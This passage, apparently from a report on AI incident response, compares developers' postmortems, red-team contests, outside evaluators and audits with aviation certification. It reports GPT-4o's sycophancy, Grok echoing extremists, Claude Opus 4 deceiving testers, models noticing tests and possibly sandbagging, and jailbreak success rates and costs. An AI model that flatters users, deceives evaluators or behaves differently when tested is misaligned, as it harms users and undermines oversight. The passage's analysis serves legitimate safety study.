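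OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave much more detail. Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

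OpenAI trains a model like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

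The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

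An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Three teams could each add ten percentage points to the weight on approval. Each team, testing only its own change, would find that the honest answer still scored highest, but the three changes together would lead the model to flatter users. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

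Before launch, the update generally did well on stored tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. It had no release test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not reached the people who approved updates.

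OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model. A few of them said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these concerns. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on the training because the new reward trained the model to win approval, and the trial measured that same approval. A flattering model would do well on both. The expert testers were the only people in the process likely to notice that something had gone wrong, but OpenAI gave their opinion less weight than the numbers. Their position was similar to that of junior officers on the traditional ship's bridge, except that OpenAI had asked its testers what they thought.

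The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI also changed its rules. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the user trial looks good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and announce subtle updates. Airlines made a comparable change when they trained first officers to speak up and captains to listen. But regulators checked that airlines did this, whereas nobody outside OpenAI investigated the April failure or had to approve the remedy.

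### Grok and Claude

xAI was much faster with Grok in July 2025, when the chatbot praised Hitler on X. The company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, dates the faulty update to about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI switched Grok's replies off.

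xAI had plenty of help noticing the posts, because Grok answers people in public threads that anyone on X can read. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes Grok's account crediting "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI find and correct faults quickly. By then xAI was deleting posts and had added a filter to catch hate speech before Grok posted it.

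Engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the replies changed. They traced the fault to old instructions that the update had accidentally restored. Under these, Grok was not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, and was to match the tone and context of a post and keep its replies engaging. As a result, it imitated extremists when replying in threads full of them. xAI removed the old code, published the new system prompt, and explained the failure on the Friday, three days after it happened. OpenAI had made a rather similar mistake by rewarding answers that pleased users.

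The explanation may have been incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, a few days before the date in the statement, to say that it should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. That change was deliberate, whereas old code sounds like an accident. Both may have contributed, and no independent investigator examined the question.

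A similar failure had occurred in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised that staff would no longer be able to alter it without review. The company had become good at removing bad instructions, but it did not prevent another change to the instructions from causing a worse failure two months later.

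Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 were less shocking and took far longer to find. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse:

- From 5 August some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers that engineers had set up for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.
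- On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words look likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and errors appeared in computer code.
- On the same day, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips. The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

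The third bug somewhat resembles Perrow's system accident. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

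Three faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations, which made it harder to look for examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's traffic change. In *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

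Other companies could learn from the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an OpenAI engineer who praised it and a programmer who noticed that Anthropic seemed to lack routine tests of small pieces of its code. Pilots learn from one another's near misses in a similar way, but a pilot can report a mistake without asking the airline, whereas Anthropic chose what to publish.

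Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. The next spring it had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder reports that on 4 March 2026 Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Two other faults overlapped with this one, including a bug shipped on 26 March. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-April the head of Claude Code was still rejecting suggestions that the company had deliberately weakened the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April, after about six weeks of complaints, and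 reset subscribers' usage limits.

So the second round of repairs was no faster than the first. The earlier faults came from the servers and the later ones from changes to the product, but in both cases users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it.

### How many people each fault reached

A rough measure of exposure is:

**users × share affected × duration**

The unit here is the user-week, one person's normal use over one week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and nearly all of them would have used GPT-4o. Allowing for the gradual rollout and rollback, the bad version was deployed for the equivalent of about four full days. That gives 500 million × 4/7, or roughly 290 million user-weeks.

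For Grok, only an upper limit can be estimated. If all 83.5 million monthly users estimated for the end of 2025 had already been using it every week in July, and all had met the fault, 16 hours would come to about 8 million user-weeks. The real number was probably far smaller, because many people use Grok privately in its own app. Readers are harder to count. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median Grok reply got only 44 views in the spring of 2025, based on a sample of 169,137 exchanges. Screenshots of the Hitler posts, however, spread much more widely.

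Anthropic has not said how many people used Sonnet 4. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server for 24 days and 16 per cent for the next six, the total equals a complete failure lasting a little over one day, or at most about 165,000 user-weeks for every million weekly users. The fault looks more widespread when counted by people instead of requests, since about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

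| Fault | Time to detect | Further time to repair | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Hours for a partial fix, 2 days for the full rollback | 290 million user-weeks |
| Grok's instructions | 7 to 13 hours | 3 to 9 hours, by switching off replies | Under 8 million user-weeks |
| Claude: wrong servers | About 4 weeks | A few days, then 2 more weeks to reach every platform | Up to 165,000 user-weeks per million users |
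| Claude: stray characters | About 8 days | Same day | Unknown |
| Claude: compiler bug | About 10 days | Same day for one model, 8 more days for another | Unknown |

Companies fixed most faults within hours or days of noticing them, and the total time varied mainly because some faults took longer to notice. Speed depends more on how obvious a fault is than on how bad it is. xAI noticed overnight that its chatbot was praising Hitler in public. OpenAI took about three days to notice flattery in private conversations, and Anthropic took about four weeks to notice that some answers were slightly worse than usual.

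A slower rollout would have reduced the exposure. If OpenAI had given its update to 1 per cent of users for the same four days, the exposure would have been about 3 million user-weeks. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, who liked it. A staged release limits the damage only if someone is tracking a measure that the fault makes worse.

### Harms that build slowly

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Families and users filed seven more lawsuits in November, four of them over suicides.

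Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update. Any part ChatGPT played in his death therefore involved an earlier version of GPT-4o, probably the one that OpenAI restored at the end of the month as more balanced. A rollback returns users to a version that had not drawn enough complaints to be withdrawn, but that version may still be unsafe. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

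That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 per cent, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, since many people are in distress for other reasons and some may have turned to ChatGPT because it helped.

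They do show how hard such a harm would be to detect. Suppose a new version made suicidal planning 1 per cent more common among the people already at risk. That would affect 12,000 more people a week but raise the share of users only from 0.15 to 0.1515 per cent, which no engineer would notice. A trial lasting a few days would miss an effect that takes months to develop. People who are harmed may not complain, and the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's engineers also apply, for good reasons, to conversations like these. Journalists, relatives and lawyers revealed the cases months after the conversations.

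*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI now tries to find more faults before release. Engineers take recent conversations, replace the old model's answer with one from the new model, and search the results for bad behaviour. Using about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI estimated how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and its typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The method would probably have caught a model that flattered everyone, if someone had told the software to look for flattery.

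It cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which at 2.5 billion messages a day could still mean 12,500 cases daily. It also simulates only one reply at a time, so it could miss a conversation that goes wrong over three months without any single reply looking alarming.

### Faults that users like

The GPT-4o update did well in its trial because people enjoyed it. Withdrawing a model is harder once people have become attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Many users protested, some saying that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. Users also preferred GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery, such as its writing style, but they had still pushed the company towards the more sycophantic model. Engadget describes trolls who criticized the repair to Grok and demanded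 the return of "MechaHitler", a name that the chatbot had given itself.

Airlines seldom have this problem, because passengers do not want a faulty aircraft back.

### Models that nobody can recall

The repair cycle depends on the developer controlling the model, and developers of open-weight models give up that control. They can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, and recommended that websites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway took down its official copy in August 2024 without giving a reason. Copies that other people had already made stayed online.

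Open weights have one advantage here, because a business that runs its own copy of a model can test a new version first or keep the old one, whereas a bad update to ChatGPT can reach 500 million people in two days. In Perrow's terms, central control couples everyone tightly to the developer's latest decision, so both faults and repairs spread fast. Open weights may well be safer for ordinary faults, but they are clearly worse for dangerous capabilities, because the people most likely to misuse a model will keep the old copy.

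### Models that the public never sees

When a developer deploys a model only internally, it keeps control of the model but has no outside users to complain about faults. Users' complaints or feedback helped to reveal the fault in all three cases of 2025. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that internally deployed models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". It also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models in tests without the safeguards that they use in public.

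A developer can still find and reverse faults in its own use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff encountered failures that the company's tests had missed, paused access to the model, and restored access with new safeguards. OpenAI regards this as support for iterative deployment, and it is a fair example of a small release exposing faults before a larger one. But OpenAI itself ran the model, judged the failures and decided when it was safe to resume.

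### Rollbacks and grounded aircraft

Aviation's equivalent of a rollback is grounding an aircraft. The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the type the next day, and the United States did on 13 March. It stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Before airlines could carry passengers on the 737 MAX again, Boeing had to redesign the software that had pushed down the noses of both crashed aircraft, and the FAA had to approve the redesign and new pilot training.

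Rolling back a model costs far less than grounding an aircraft fleet, so companies are readier to do it. OpenAI lost little by returning to an older GPT-4o, while grounding the 737 MAX cost Boeing something like $20 billion. That expense gives aircraft makers and regulators a motive to hesitate. After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if it wasn't repaired. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people.

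But neither imposing nor lifting a grounding requires the manufacturer's consent. OpenAI has faced something similar with ChatGPT at least once. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

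## Testing by outsiders and governments

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's errors only after the faulty versions were live. Outside testers try to find faults earlier, including ones that ordinary users would never meet, such as a way to get help with a biological weapon. They also have less reason than the developer to judge a model favourably just before its launch. Members of the public attack models for prizes, and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research study them for dangerous abilities. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do both kinds of testing.

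Outside testers, including governments, can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. An aircraft maker has no such choice, because American airlines may carry passengers only in types of aircraft that the FAA has certified.

| Testers | Who grants access | Version and time | Who may publish | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contests and bounties | The developer or an organiser | Usually a released model, for some weeks | Usually the organiser or developer | None |
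| METR and Apollo Research | The developer, by private contract | Often an early version, for days or weeks | The evaluator, sometimes after the developer's review | None |
| UK and US government bodies | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Versions before and after release, for periods that vary | The agency, within the agreement | None under the agreements |
| FAA, for aircraft | The law | The design that airlines will fly, for years | The FAA | Yes |

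The entries for AI describe common practice, because developers rarely publish the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can greatly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

### Public contests and bug bounties

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that someone can fix the fault. In the spring of 2025, the company Gray Swan AI and the UK institute invited anyone to red-team 22 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In 44 realistic situations, nearly 2,000 people tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

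That is about one attempt in 30. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone would have a 29 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 97 per cent chance in a hundred. Real attempts were not independent, since contestants learned as they went and some agents were weaker than others. But the organisers then tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, and nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

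The contest also produced evidence that the problem won't disappear just because models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how well models resisted these attacks with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. Differences in those scores accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is encouraging about companies that want to protect their models, but the others won't get good safeguards just by making their models more capable.

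A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT Agent, meaning a single technique that would defeat its safeguards on all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. OpenAI chose participants from those who applied and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing began after the launch. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but an agreement this broad also stops the finder from telling the public how easy it was to find.

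Many people find faults outside such programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Defeating safeguards often breaks a company's terms of use, so an honest researcher may lose their account. American pilots had a similar problem until 1975, when they gained immunity and a neutral body to receive their reports. A neutral body would be useful for AI too, because attacks in the 2025 contest that worked on one model often worked on others, and reporting such an attack to only one company leaves its competitors exposed.

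### Independent evaluators

METR, a non-profit, measures how much models can do without human help and whether this could make them dangerous. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR test the model and see some of its written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model's training, which METR could not have answered by testing alone. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but readers have to trust both organisations on this. METR had deeper access in 2026, when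 it investigated the conduct of OpenAI's agents, but it again needed OpenAI's permission.

Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 had a clearer effect. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company, because the model deceived people so readily in the tests. Anthropic traced much of the behaviour to a mistake in training and released a later version in which it judged the problem largely fixed. It also published Apollo's advice in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. But Anthropic itself decided whether the fix was good enough, and another company could have ignored the advice and left it out of the system card.

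Evaluators can test a public product without asking anyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks:

- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000.
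- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300. In its weakest area, Grok failed for $24.

A ranking like this can damage the reputation of companies with weak safeguards. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could meet it without inventing anything. However, the ranking came after all four models were already on sale, and anyone with $24 could have discovered Grok's weak safeguards before FAR.AI did.

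Rankings also depend on how the tester defines success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Until there is, a company that does badly on one measure can usually cite another on which it does better.

### Government testers

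The UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The 2024 agreements remain in force in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

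Developers often give the American centre versions of their models that the public does not get, with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out whether a model that normally refuses questions about nerve agents is able to answer them in detail. If it is, only the safeguards keep users from getting those answers. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with information that private evaluators are not allowed to see.

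Brundage and colleagues report that the two governments' testers found safety problems before some releases, and that the developers then addressed them. OpenAI said that in 2025 the American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. It also said that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that these had led to changes.

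A repair in one business day matches the fastest repairs to faults that users found, and the testers found this fault before any known attacker did. But the account comes from the developer, and companies have little reason to publicise warnings that they ignored. Neither agency publishes a full list of the faults it reported and what became of them, so nobody outside can work out what proportion developers fixed.

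The UK institute has better evidence that safeguards have improved. Its staff attacked two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, including real-time monitoring of conversations, and to faster fixes for reported jailbreaks.

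This comparison covers only two systems, in the area that companies defend best. The same institute found that simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Models that resisted requests about biology were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Seven hours may deter a curious teenager, but not a well-funded group that hires an expert. But success in these tests means that a model gave a forbidden answer, which may be wrong or useless to someone without training.

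The AI Security Institute usually needs a developer's permission to test a model, but it can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as it likes. According to its website, it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing before release is most important for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, but their developers still have no duty to allow it.

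The American agency is also in a much weaker position than the British one. In November 2026 ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation of the American centre, which had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politicians might soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

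Perrow would probably have sided with the critics, since outsiders can hardly watch an agency that doesn't publish. The centre may still be telling developers about faults in private, and the developers may be fixing them, but customers, courts and other companies learn nothing from that.

### Agents without published tests

Developers often test the model and say little about the product they build with it. The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers used public information and asked the developers about it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results:

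| What developers had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of their own safety tests | 5 |
| Any data from outside testing | 7 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

Thirteen of the agents worked with a very high degree of independence, and developers had published safety evaluations of only four of them. Agents that operate a web browser were missing the most safety information, at 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for chat agents.

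A developer that publishes nothing may still have tested its product, so these figures measure secrecy better than carelessness. Most of the agents outside China also run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers do publish safety tests. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, does not think those tests are enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. The 2025 contest supports him, since an agent can send a forbidden payment that the same model could not send if it only wrote text.

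The FAA also certifies engines and aircraft separately, because an aircraft with a certified engine can still be unsafe.

### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

A test is only useful if the model behaves the same way during it as it would anywhere else. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 per cent of cases when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects four tests out of five, the testers will see harm in only 1 per cent of cases. If it learns to detect all of them, they will see none, so its record will improve as the tests become less informative.

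The UK institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. It found no model that openly reasoned about sandbagging, though a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

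The problem soon worsened. In early 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's outputs referred so often to the possibility of being in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo had seen no severe misbehaviour, but did not consider this very informative. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model. An aircraft maker with inconclusive test flights would have had to conduct more.

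Tests can also become too easy. In its review of models released up to October 2025, the UK institute described a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to complete a long attack by itself. Models were getting better at the first of nine stages but seldom managed the second or third. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that about a year later OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built. Once models can finish the hardest test, it no longer measures the limits of their abilities, and testers have to build a new one before the next release.

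Harder tests create new dangers. The AI Security Institute had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents acted against real people during one of them, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What a rigorous audit would require

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Testing a finished model cannot show whether thieves could steal it, whether staff use a more dangerous one internally, or whether managers overruled the safety team. To find out, auditors would need to interview staff and see training records, the model's internals, the minutes of decisions and how the company divides its computing power.

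The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors mostly examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 require progressively stronger proof, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either level.

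METR's work on GPT-5 shows why the grades matter. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR's conclusions more informative, but METR had only limited ways to check those answers. If an answer was wrong, any conclusion based on it could also be wrong, even if METR had done its own tests well.

Another difficulty is that auditors have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be prevented from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Tasca's shipping cases suggest that even these measures might not be enough, because the investigators who went easy on shipowners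 were public officials whom the owners did not pay.

An audit finding could also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their systems constantly. The paper recommends occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. It also recommends new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of the rest. Each finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Under this system, an auditor's approval of GPT-4o would not have covered the April 2025 update.

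Many of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that assess AI companies or promote audits, including METR and Apollo. These organisations could gain work from the paper's proposals, but they also have the most direct experience of what developers refuse to show. The paper concedes that auditing can turn into box-ticking. It also warns that if only careful companies take part, they will bear the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

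### Proposals for a standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led, industry-funded organisation that would test advanced models for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities before release. Testing could start as voluntary and might later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Hassabis argued that the government's recent emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed the need for predictable procedures. Those restrictions also show that the American government can act against a model even though its testing agreements give it no such power.

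His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes mainly from the law, which requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI body with the same structure but voluntary membership would lack that source of power. Shared funding could still improve on private contracts, since a tester that every company pays has less to fear from annoying one of them. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal.

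CNN reported that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of this kind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes other ideas from the same week. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make developers let outside evaluators into their development work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access". Both ideas would let outsiders examine models that companies use only internally, which tests of public products don't cover. Elon Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show an unreleased model to a rival.

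Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, ways to tell others about a failed test, and a duty to fix what testers find.

The accord the companies signed two weeks later contained no such duty. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, joined President Trump in the accord, under which each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had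 promised to.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant partly to stop models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will hire its own auditor, an arrangement that worries Brundage and colleagues. An audit under the accord could still be good, but its quality will depend mostly on the company that commissions it.

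The government's own testing plans are even harder to judge. In August the White House completed a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to pass, but when the rules are secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed them.

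### Aircraft certification

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate. They agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then runs analyses, ground tests and test flights, and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate, and the manufacturer must get approval for significant changes to the design. Boeing launched the 737 MAX 10 in 2017, and at the end of 2025 the FAA still had not certified it, so Boeing could not deliver any to airlines.

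Aircraft certification is only partly independent, because the FAA does not have enough staff to check everything and authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When the first 737 MAX was certified this way, FAA officials did not fully understand the software that later helped to cause two crashes. They had relied on Boeing for information, as AI evaluators nearly always rely on developers. Compulsory testing therefore does not guarantee that the tester knows enough, but it does prevent a manufacturer from avoiding awkward questions by declining the test.

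AI developers could reasonably object that a process lasting years would not suit products that change every few weeks. Aircraft rules also draw on decades of crashes and a good understanding of flight, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure an AI model's safeguards. If governments made today's tests compulsory, companies might simply learn to pass them, and the paperwork could grow as it has on ships. But even an imperfect compulsory test could catch the worst cases. FAR.AI needed only $24 to defeat Grok's safeguards in one area, and a regulator with the power to refuse a release could have made xAI fix them first.

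## Launches under time pressure

An AI developer chooses both its launch date and its tests, while Boeing has to wait for FAA approval. If the developer sets the date first and other work runs late, the simplest way to keep the date is to test less.

Suppose a company allows twelve weeks for a new model, eight to finish training it and four to test it. Training takes three weeks longer than planned. If the launch date does not move, the testers get one week instead of four, so a delay equal to a quarter of the schedule removes three quarters of the testing time. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon* faced a similar problem, because he had to reach port in time for the tide.

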